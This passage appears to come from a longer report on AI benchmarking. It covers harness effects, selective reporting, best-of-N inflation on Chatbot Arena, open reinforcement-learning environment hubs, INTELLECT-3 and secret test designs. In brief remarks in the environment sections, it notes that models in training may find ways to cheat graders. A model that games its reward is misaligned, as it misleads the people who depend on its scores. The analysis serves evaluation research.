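Even a multiple-choice exam can give very different results with different test software. Batzner and colleagues cite published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, which differed because of the software used. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that every stage of a test, starting with the prompt, involves choices that can affect the result.

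The choices matter more when a model has to act over many steps. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a second harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

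Context management means choosing which parts of its earlier work a model can still read. A long attempt can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the software has to shorten or drop some of it. If the software drops a rule that the model worked out fifty moves earlier, the model has to discover the rule again.

A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software cares more about the 99.9% score. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the 62.7% score, which the foundation treats as its like-for-like figure. A standard harness can still suit one model better than another by accident, so the 62.7% may understate what Astra can do. An outside group can repeat the 99.9% result only while OpenAI offers those features.

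The choice of harness also affects the cost of a result. On CocoaBench, a test of general computer work, Batzner and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code cost less than the benchmark's own agent harness for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's, even though both models come from the same company.

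### Developers report different tests

Readers could avoid rerunning tests if developers reported the same ones under similar conditions, but developers mostly don't. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 each appeared in the announcement of only one model.

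The most common benchmark, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. A buyer comparing two new models may therefore find few scores in common, and those may come from different harnesses.

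Some of the variety is reasonable, since a company that has built a coding model will report coding tests, and new abilities need new benchmarks. Baack and colleagues also looked only at public announcements, so the technical documents may contain more shared results. But developers alone choose which benchmarks to report, and they can leave out those on which their models did badly. Developers also helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created.

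Criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the report.

### Chatbot Arena and the private variants

A shared leaderboard offers a way around this, since one organisation tests everyone's models in the same way. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, became the best known. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who haven't all met each other. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

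$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

Developers can test models on Arena under invented names before release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated which developers did this and what they gained. They assembled records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find out who was behind the models with invented names, they also collected 5,800 matches from the live site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models.

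"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. It found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they did not release, so they could test many and release the one with the highest score.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Arena has a limited number of votes for each copy, so each measured score is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The copies might score 1194, 1207, 1188, 1203, 1215, 1199, 1210, 1192, 1201 and 1185, for an average of 1199. If the developer releases the highest-scoring copy, the leaderboard shows 1215, although that copy is no better than the other nine.

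On average, the best of $N$ copies scores

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + m_N\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the typical error, and $m_N$ is a number that grows slowly with $N$. If the errors follow a bell curve, $m_N$ is about 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation if the error is 5 points | Average inflation if the error is 10 points |
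|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the experiment showed only statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Noise is the reason that picking the best result raises the score, and larger margins of error raise it more.

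Arena has a better argument about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing raised the best score, but they describe the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection. By the formula above, the first description implies a spread of about 65 points and the second about 27, while the margins of error on the two identical copies suggest about 10.

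Arena estimates an inflation of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table for an error of 5 points. But its rules let it list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 votes the error would be nearer 8.5 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 17. A model with that advantage would win only slightly more votes, but the advantage is as large as the gap that contained four models.

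Real variants are rarely identical, so picking the best also finds models that voters truly prefer. If $\tau$ is the spread in the variants' true scores, the share of the apparent gain that comes from luck is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

If the error is 10 points, luck accounts for half of the gain when the true spread is 10 and a tenth when it is 30. The rest of the gain is real because it comes from finding a better model, and Arena says that helping developers find their best models is a good thing. It is still an advantage over a developer that submitted one model without first testing it on Arena's voters.

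Arena also says that the inflation from luck disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, an inflation of 11 points based on 3,000 early votes falls to about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and keeps falling. The ranking is least reliable in the days after a release, when most people look at it.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the unpublished results. Even if the released model's score ends up accurate, readers never learn how the other 26 variants did, so they cannot tell whether the developer needed one attempt or 27 to reach third place.

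### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere's private tests in that period were part of their experiment.

They had also called the policy undisclosed. Arena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does explain that providers could test such models anonymously. But Arena also promised that a future version would say explicitly that providers could test several variants. A small laboratory reading the earlier rules could easily have missed that option.

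Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena (2026) sets out the current rules, last updated in April.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results of private tests only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
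| Remove closed and open models in equal shares | No such rule |
| Show users the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain | All public models usually have an equal chance, with more exposure for new and leading ones |
| List every model removed from voting | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena accepted the recommendation about removals and partly accepted the one about sampling. Under the earlier rules in LMArena (2025), models with higher scores were more likely to appear. Arena rejected the two recommendations that would have restricted private testing. Instead, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score just before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will publish, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*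 also records changes to the scoring methods.

Meanwhile, Arena became a business, launching its first paid evaluation product in September 2025, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. According to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, its revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and businesses, and OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to refine their models. Sacra, an investment-research firm, says the company's revenue depends on how much testing customers do.

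The companies that Arena ranks are among its customers, and it earns more when they test more, so a strict limit on private variants might cost it money. There is no evidence that payment affects anyone's rank. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data. Outsiders can do some checking with the public votes, but they can't check the private tests.

### User data and open-weight models

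Testing on Arena also gives developers data. Every match sends a real user's question to two models, and a developer that serves its own model receives every question put to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model, according to Singh and colleagues. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and the 83 open-weight models combined 29.7%.

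Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training copies of one model on different data mixtures. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, while the copy trained on none won 23.5%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a judging model in place of human voters, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can become much better at Arena's kind of question without improving much elsewhere, the same familiarity problem as with Mercor's training tasks.

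The two sides also disagreed about how well Arena represents open models. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues count models with downloadable weights separately from "fully open-source" ones, which received 8.9% of the data. Together, the two groups account for 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Open models left the leaderboard more often. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Of those that disappeared without notice, 64% were open-weight or open-source. The scores of such models become less reliable because they are no longer compared with newer models.

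Other private tests include open-weight models when their owners choose to. Mercor's January comparison on APEX-Agents included two. Owners have little reason to exclude these models for secrecy, because they can run downloaded weights on their own computers without sending the private tasks to anyone. Testing a closed model normally means sending the tasks to the company that made it. But someone has to pay for those computers, and readers are often more interested in the famous commercial models. In the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most often tested systems. A university group that has trained its own version of an open-weight model can run any public benchmark on it right away, but has to persuade the owner of a private benchmark that the model is worth testing.

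### Scale AI's leaderboards

Scale AI, the data vendor behind SWE-bench Pro, runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models using private questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses Scale and Chatbot Arena as private evaluators, organisations that hide some or all of their testing process. Arena's questions come from the public, whereas Scale chooses the questions itself, runs the tests and decides which models to list, so a developer that disagrees with its score cannot take the same test elsewhere.

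Cruz and Aji (2026) write in *LLM Olympiad* that private leaderboards are valuable because secrecy makes it harder to tune a model to the test. But they add that closed tests make it hard to understand why a score has changed, and that developers can still try many versions in private and publish only the good results.

Scale's other interests make the lack of outside checks more serious. It sells training data to companies whose models it could rank, and its part-owner, Meta, also makes models. Nothing suggests that Scale has favoured Meta or its customers. But Singh and colleagues could study Arena only because it had published many votes and anyone could collect more on its website. An outsider who suspected a similar problem at Scale would have little to examine beyond the scores.

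### What it costs, and a shared record of results

Money is often the remaining obstacle to running open benchmarks. At about $20,000 a model, comparing ten models on Epoch AI's set of unsolved Erdős problems would cost around $200,000. Running each model three times, to see how much the scores vary by chance, would cost $600,000, which is more than many university groups could spend on one comparison. OpenAI would spend $600,000 in about 17 minutes if it spent its projected $19 billion for research computing evenly over 2026.

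Most tests are much cheaper than that one, but running many of them is still expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their figure excludes the extra cost of agent benchmarks, failed attempts, repeated runs and human marking, which they expect would multiply it many times over.

They therefore want people to reuse results instead of paying for them again. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval research coalition, collects scores from papers, leaderboards and test logs and stores them in one format. Each record shows who ran the test, whether they also made the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used, and how to read the score. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Programs automatically convert the output of three widely used evaluation tools to the shared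 format. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

A shared format prevents some simple mistakes. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). For the same predictions on one common text, Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 if the calculation averages over tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and 8.79 if it averages over whole words. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the collection keeps both and shows how the conditions differed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for making evaluation reports easier to interpret, uses the same format, which has a field for the name and version of the testing software.

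The main weakness is that people can only share what they recorded. For 98% of the results, the source doesn't identify the service or platform that ran the model, even though the same weights can behave differently on different platforms. Averaged across the 31 formats in the collection, only 23% of results include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Companies can also contribute a score from a private test without sharing its questions or answers. This saves other researchers the cost of running the test, but they can't find errors like the empty answers in HELM.

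## The open supply of environments and who pays for it

Shared scores are enough for someone who only wants results, but training a model or rerunning a test with changes requires the environment itself, and environments are hard to share. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) explains that many training programs keep environments in subfolders of their own code. An outsider who wants to correct one task then has to learn how the whole program is organized first.

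In August 2025 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that sells computing power and training software, opened the Environments Hub, where people can publish environments separately from any training program. The launch announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), criticized startups that build environments only to sell them to a few large closed laboratories. The company feared that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. It also wanted environments for training its own next model, INTELLECT-3.

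### What an environment package contains

An environment on the Hub is a Python package that users install with one command. Its author builds it with verifiers, an open library from Prime Intellect. The package holds a dataset in which each row is one task, a procedure for running an attempt, and a rubric of one or more scoring functions. If there are several functions, the author gives each a weight, and the score is

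$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the result of function $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. With a weight of 0.8 on the right answer and 0.2 on the right format, a correct answer in the wrong format scores 0.8.

The name-sorting environment in *Exploring Environments Hub* shows why it helps to be able to read these functions. The grader measures how similar the model's list is to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises the result to the fourth power, so a list that is 90% similar scores 0.66 and one that is 50% similar scores 0.06. The small model's average of 0.578 after training therefore doesn't mean it put 58% of the names in the right place. The walkthrough also gives the environment's version, 0.1.5, so a reader can install the same grader even if the author has since changed it.

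Developers can build complicated environments by reusing simpler ones. The library's basic layer handles tasks and scores, and further layers add multi-turn conversations, tools, an isolated container for running code, and finally software tests. A training run can also combine several environments into one, using a label on each task to send the attempt to the right grader.

The same package works for both training and testing. The Hub offers ready-to-run versions of public benchmarks such as AIME 2025 and Terminal-Bench, and users are responsible for keeping them out of training. This makes it easier to train on published tests, by accident or on purpose.

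### OpenEnv, NeMo Gym, Harbor and Inspect

Several other open projects overlap with the Hub. Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025 to give environments a common interface. A training program calls `reset()` to start a fresh copy, `step()` to send an action and receive the result, and `close()` to shut the copy down. Each environment runs in a Docker container. Hugging Face hosts a collection of environments where people can attempt the tasks by hand before training a model on them. It also expects developers to keep using an environment after training, as the finished model's workspace.

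NeMo Gym is Nvidia's library for training environments. The Terminal-Bench team made Harbor, which runs tasks like the benchmark's in many containers at once. Inspect began as an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Project | Main use | What it shares | Licence for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifiers | Training and testing | A library; the Hub hosts environments built with it | MIT |
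| OpenEnv | Training and deployment | A common interface and a hosted collection | BSD 3-Clause |
| NeMo Gym | Training | A library with ready-made environments | Apache 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench and Harbor | Testing, also training | Tasks with tests and reference solutions; software to run them | Apache 2.0 |
| Inspect | Testing | A framework, with a companion collection of ready-made tests | MIT |

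These licences all let a company change the code and keep its changes private, so a closed laboratory can repair an open environment's grader and write harder tasks for it without sharing either. Open developers can't do the same with a vendor's product. The licences cover only the projects' own code, so a dataset or commercial program inside an environment remains under its own licence terms, as Microsoft Excel does in Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet environment.

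### Bounties and the number of environments

Just over 30 researchers and companies contributed to the Hub during its trial week. Two months after the launch, it had more than 400 environments, and by 2026 the total had reportedly passed 2,500.

Prime Intellect paid for part of this growth. Its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) describes bounties of $100–500 for simple environments, which anyone may attempt, and from $1,000 to more than $5,000 for harder ones, which builders must apply for. Builders in the second group who recreate an established benchmark must first reproduce the known scores of several models. This should catch errors in the copying, but any faults in the original benchmark will carry over. The company also runs a residency for environment builders and has committed hundreds of thousands of dollars in grants.

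These bounties and grants are small next to commercial prices. A bounty pays for a whole environment, while vendors charge $200–2,000 for a single task. If the grants came to $300,000, they would pay for 60–300 of the harder environments, or for one commercial copy of a product like Slack. At $200 an hour, a $500 bounty pays for two and a half hours of an expert's time. A programmer may be able to adapt a public benchmark in that time, but a panel of lawyers couldn't invent a case and write its documents.

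The number of environments is a poor measure of how much useful material the Hub contains. One environment may hold a single word game and another 20,000 coding tasks. When Prime Intellect announced the figure of 400, it counted just over 80 reviewed implementations, or about one in five. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect says that the most popular environments tend to be the examples in the documentation, such as one for the game Wordle. Another popular one, WikiSearch, is a template for searching Wikipedia. Users replace its documents with their own, so each published copy adds to the total but teaches much the same skill.

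Some of the better environments may never reach the Hub. Brown said that many of the people his company works with keep their environments private and use the public ones for comparison. But his colleague Johannes Hagemann pointed to more demanding public work by the residents, including environments for software engineering, medical physics and cybersecurity.

A random sample would give a better idea of quality than the total count. Reviewers could take 100 environments, look for near-copies, solve some tasks by hand, and check whether the graders reject good answers or accept bad ones. If 30 of the 100 had serious faults, the share in the whole collection would probably be between about 21% and 39%. Anyone could do this without the owners' permission, which isn't possible with a vendor's catalogue.

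Training can also reveal faults in an environment. A model that practises in it thousands of times is likely to find any easy way to cheat the grader, and the experimenters can then examine how it earned its points. According to Brown, companies that sell environments are interested in using such trial runs to check their products before a frontier laboratory trains on them. Open tools can therefore improve proprietary environments.

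### What went into INTELLECT-3

In late 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3, a large test of what open environments can do. Its developers started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and published the trained weights, the training software and the environments.

| Subject | Tasks available for reinforcement learning | Where the tasks came from | How the grader works |
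|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Four public collections | A fixed rule, then a judging model |
| Code | 8,600 | Mostly an earlier Prime Intellect dataset | Up to 15 software tests |
| Science | 29,300 | MegaScience, a public collection | A fixed rule and a judging model |
| Logic puzzles | 11,600 | SynLogic, a public collection | Programs that check the solution |
| Web research | 2,200 | DeepDive, a public dataset from Z.ai | 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise |

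Mathematics, science and logic make up about 85% of these tasks. The developers also built two software-engineering environments and prepared more than 20,000 containers with code projects already installed. None of these tasks or environments resembles Mercor's consulting projects or a customer database, although the Hub had some legal and financial tasks by then.

All five environments in the table appear under Prime Intellect's own account, and their tasks came largely from datasets that were already public. Most of the work behind these tasks seems to have come from the researchers who published those datasets, and Prime Intellect's staff turned the datasets into working environments. The company has said that it also trained and tested the model on environments from the community.

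Senghaas and colleagues found that their fixed rule for grading mathematics rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct answers, so they added a small judging model to recheck every answer the rule marked wrong. The judge recovers correct answers written in an unusual form, but it can't catch wrong answers that the rule accepted, and it can mistakenly accept wrong answers that the rule had rejected. The team also discarded attempts in which the container for running code failed, so that the model being trained wasn't penalised for a software fault.

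For four of the five subjects, they measured difficulty by having a small Qwen model attempt each task 8 or 16 times, and removed the tasks it solved too often. During training they sorted the tasks again by how often INTELLECT-3 succeeded, and dropped those on which its attempts all succeeded or all failed, because the training method needs mixed results. Tasks chosen this way may still be too easy for a frontier laboratory's models.

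The check on the web-research environment is less convincing. The team trained a small model in it, first on 884 example attempts and then with 122 steps of reinforcement learning, and took the rising score as proof that the environment worked. A rising score shows that the model could learn something from the grader, but the score would also rise if the model had found a way to cheat. Someone would need to read a sample of the attempts to check whether it had.

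### How well INTELLECT-3 did

INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on the mathematics exam AIME 2025 and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. Its LiveCodeBench score was 8% above that of GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished model. Both models were trained from the same base model, so this is close to a direct comparison between INTELLECT-3's open training recipe and Z.ai's internal one.

INTELLECT-3's results came only partly from the environments. Before any reinforcement learning, it learned by imitation from large public datasets, including one from Nvidia whose worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1-0528. Some of its skill in mathematics and code therefore came from DeepSeek's model. Prime Intellect also ran the tests itself, but it used public environments from the Hub, so an outsider with enough computing power can repeat them, unlike most developers' tests.

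For mathematics and programming puzzles, the open supply was good enough in 2025 to train a model competitive with others of its size. There is much less evidence on office work. Chi and colleagues' small model gained about four points on spreadsheet tasks after training on material from public forums, while Mercor's largest model gained about 11 points on professional tasks after training on commercial ones. The models, tests and amounts of training all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the training tasks.

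Computing for INTELLECT-3 probably cost more than its environments did. The team used 512 Nvidia H200 processors over two months, or about 740,000 processor-hours if they ran throughout. At an assumed rental price of $2–3 per processor-hour, that would cost $1.5–2.2 million, several times as much as a few hundred thousand dollars in grants for environments.

### Why companies give environments away

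Prime Intellect can afford to give environments away because customers who use them still need somewhere to train, which creates demand for its paid services. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* lists the company's sources of revenue as renting out processors, managing training runs, serving models, and hosting the sandboxes in which models run code.

When thousands of attempts run at once, a program has to start a sandboxed container for each one and pass commands to it quickly. Senghaas and colleagues found that a standard setup took up to 2.5 seconds per command at that scale, even when the code needed only milliseconds to run. They built a faster system, which ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at a time for INTELLECT-3's coding tasks. Anyone can download those tasks, but a small group would struggle to build a similar system and may prefer to rent one.

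Investors have backed Prime Intellect's plan with $130 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (July 2026). The company's announcement, published by Intel Capital as *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, reported that annualised revenue had passed $100 million in under a year. Nvidia's investment arm took part in the round, and Nvidia is also a customer.

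The individual investors include Brendan Foody of Mercor and Winston Weinberg of Harvey. Foody, a founder of one of the largest vendors, thus owns part of Prime Intellect, which set out to offer an alternative to those vendors. The investment could still help Mercor, because Mercor can sell training tasks only to organisations that can train models, and Prime Intellect is trying to increase their number. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was an earlier investor, according to The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*.

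Companies have other reasons to release environments. Harvey sells software to law firms, so it benefits if anyone's model gets better at legal work, and its public benchmark gives developers something to train on. Mercor's published tasks serve partly as a sample of those it sells. Prime Intellect invites benchmark makers to show samples of their work on the Hub, and software companies to sponsor environments built around their tools. Sponsorship brings in money but favours skills that help sell the sponsors' products.

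### Nvidia's purchases

Nvidia spends money on both the open and the closed supply. Its Nemotron models are open-weight, and developers who adopt them need processors, which Nvidia sells. Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia paid Mercor for data from experts in law, finance and science, which was used in the two latest Nemotron releases. The article gives one quarter's payments as "millions" of dollars in one place and "tens of millions" in another. A group of Mercor's employees reportedly works almost entirely for Nvidia, which also buys from Turing and Scale AI.

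So a model that anyone can download may have learned from tasks that nobody outside the two companies can see. Nvidia does publish some of its training data, which benefited INTELLECT-3. But the weights alone don't give other developers the tasks that Mercor's experts wrote.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts the OpenEnv collection and more than three million models. Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) gives the price as $12.93 billion and notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support every model builder and that "Nvidia compute will not be required" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise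 and still make models on the site run fastest on its own processors.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't closed. According to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing.

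When Huang resigned in November, it was briefly unclear whether his successor would share his enthusiasm for open models. Delangue promised to keep "fighting for open-source AI" (Pragya, *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, 2026), and the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November (Marketplace, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman*, 2026).

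If a future owner lost interest, open licences would let people keep using the environments they had downloaded and publish them somewhere else. It would be harder to replace the site where 18 million developers already look for models and data. Prime Intellect's Hub is one alternative for environments, but Nvidia has invested in Prime Intellect too.

### Whether free environments will undercut the vendors

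The blogger andersonbcdefg advises programmers against founding environment companies, partly because of projects like the Hub. If laboratories can use good environments for free, a paid one has to be much better. He also expects prices to fall as more people enter the business, helped by language models that can write environments. He has used Claude to help him add several games to an open collection.

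A free task still costs money to train on, however. Suppose a paid task costs $p$, each task needs computing worth $c$, and all paid tasks are sound, while a share $b$ of the free ones is useless. A laboratory that trains on everything pays $p+c$ for each sound paid task and $c/(1-b)$ for each sound free one. The free tasks are the more expensive choice when

$$b>\frac{p}{p+c}$$

If a task sells for $1,000 and uses $2,400 of computing, as Mechanize estimates, buying tasks becomes the better choice once 29% of the free ones are useless. A university group that spends $100 on computing per task would be better off with free tasks unless more than 91% were useless. Both thresholds are probably too low, because vendors also sell faulty tasks and a laboratory can remove some bad ones before training. The comparison still helps explain why small developers are happy with open collections while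 frontier laboratories pay for quality.

The opposite claim, that laboratories will always pay for what their rivals lack, is too strong, because laboratories can build environments themselves and, as andersonbcdefg points out, even an exclusive environment loses its value once models have learned the skill. Still, a free environment can't give a laboratory an advantage over its rivals, because they have it too, and buyers who pay the premium for exclusive rights evidently value that advantage.

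Free alternatives have not visibly reduced the vendors' sales so far. Judging by the June 2026 figure in Asianet Newsable, Mercor's annualised revenue had roughly quadrupled since September 2025, the month after the Hub opened. However, demand grew so quickly in that period that it could have hidden some loss of business. The vendors most at risk are those that sell simple website copies or coding tasks from public projects, which a program can produce cheaply. Tasks that depend on a company's private code or weeks of specialist work are much harder to replace with a $500 bounty.

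Vendors could also add to the open supply by publishing old tasks, provided they haven't sold the exclusive rights. Tasks that have become too easy for frontier models may still suit small open-weight ones, and a vendor would lose few sales by publishing them a year or two late.

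## Ways to keep a test secret and still let others check it

Open tasks suit training, but a published test can leak into training data, and outsiders may be unable to spot mistakes in a private one. Several groups have therefore designed tests that stay secret from some people, or for a limited time, but still give outsiders something to check.

A test is hardest to keep secret when the model is closed, because the test's owner has to send the tasks to the developer's servers unless the developer lets the model's weights leave those servers.

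| Design | Who holds the tasks | Where a closed model runs | Whom outsiders must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample beside private sets | The test's owner | On the developer's servers, which receive the tasks | The owner, and the developer's promise to delete the tasks | New tasks every year or so |
| Sealed exam | A small committee until the exam, then everyone | On the developer's servers | The committee, and the developer's promise not to change the model | Tasks that serve only once |
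| Community-run test | Many contributors, until each test retires | On the developer's servers | Contributors, reviewers and whoever runs the central server | A constant supply of tests and reviews |
| Fingerprint published in advance | The owner | No change | The owner, on everything except later changes to the tasks | Almost nothing |
| Protected computation | The evaluator | Inside a processor whose memory neither side can read | The chip makers, the cloud company and the authors of any code that nobody inspected | Legal agreements and code review |

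### A public sample beside private sets

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. A task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that the public can see 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks, while 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks stay hidden.

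ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. It sends the tasks to the developers' servers and requires each developer to agree not to keep them. It admits that some tasks may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

Only a few people have access to the private set, which is used to decide the organisation's annual contest. Contestants hand over their programs, which run without internet access on four Nvidia L4 processors for at most 12 hours, so nobody has to send the tasks anywhere. ARC Prize (2025) also required teams to publish their solutions before receiving an official private score, which let others study the winning methods. But developers of closed models won't hand over their weights, so the best-protected set can't test the models that most people want to compare. The hardware and time limit also restrict how much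 a model can write. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, could write about 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two.

The semi-private arrangement depends on the developer's terms. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have exposed the hidden tasks. The Decoder later compared Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize and Anthropic had apparently found a workaround.

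ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public tasks, so scores there should be somewhat higher. If the gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This check is hard to apply to ARC-AGI-2 because its two sets are about equally difficult, so a model should show almost no gap whether it was trained on both sets or neither.

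Chance also makes the comparison less certain. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public evaluation tasks, which its designers had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The paper treats the 3.2-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting. But with 120 tasks in each set, the formula used earlier for FrontierMath gives a 95% range for the true gap of about −8 to +14 points, though careful matching of the two sets would narrow it somewhat. The result is therefore compatible with either no overfitting or a good deal of it. ARC Prize's current rule for outside submissions accepts an ARC-AGI-2 score only if the two results are within 3 points of each other, so a system with no overfitting could fail by chance.

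The same system's 94.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 is better evidence, because its designers had not tuned it on that benchmark. The test was still not completely blind, since 400 of ARC-AGI-2's public training tasks came from ARC-AGI-1, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

A public sample can also show outsiders what the hidden tasks are like, but only if it is representative. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its public games are deliberately unrepresentative, leaving out some of the mechanics in the private games so that developers can't prepare for them. This protects the test better than ARC-AGI-2's large public set does, but it gives outsiders a poorer basis for judging the hidden tasks.

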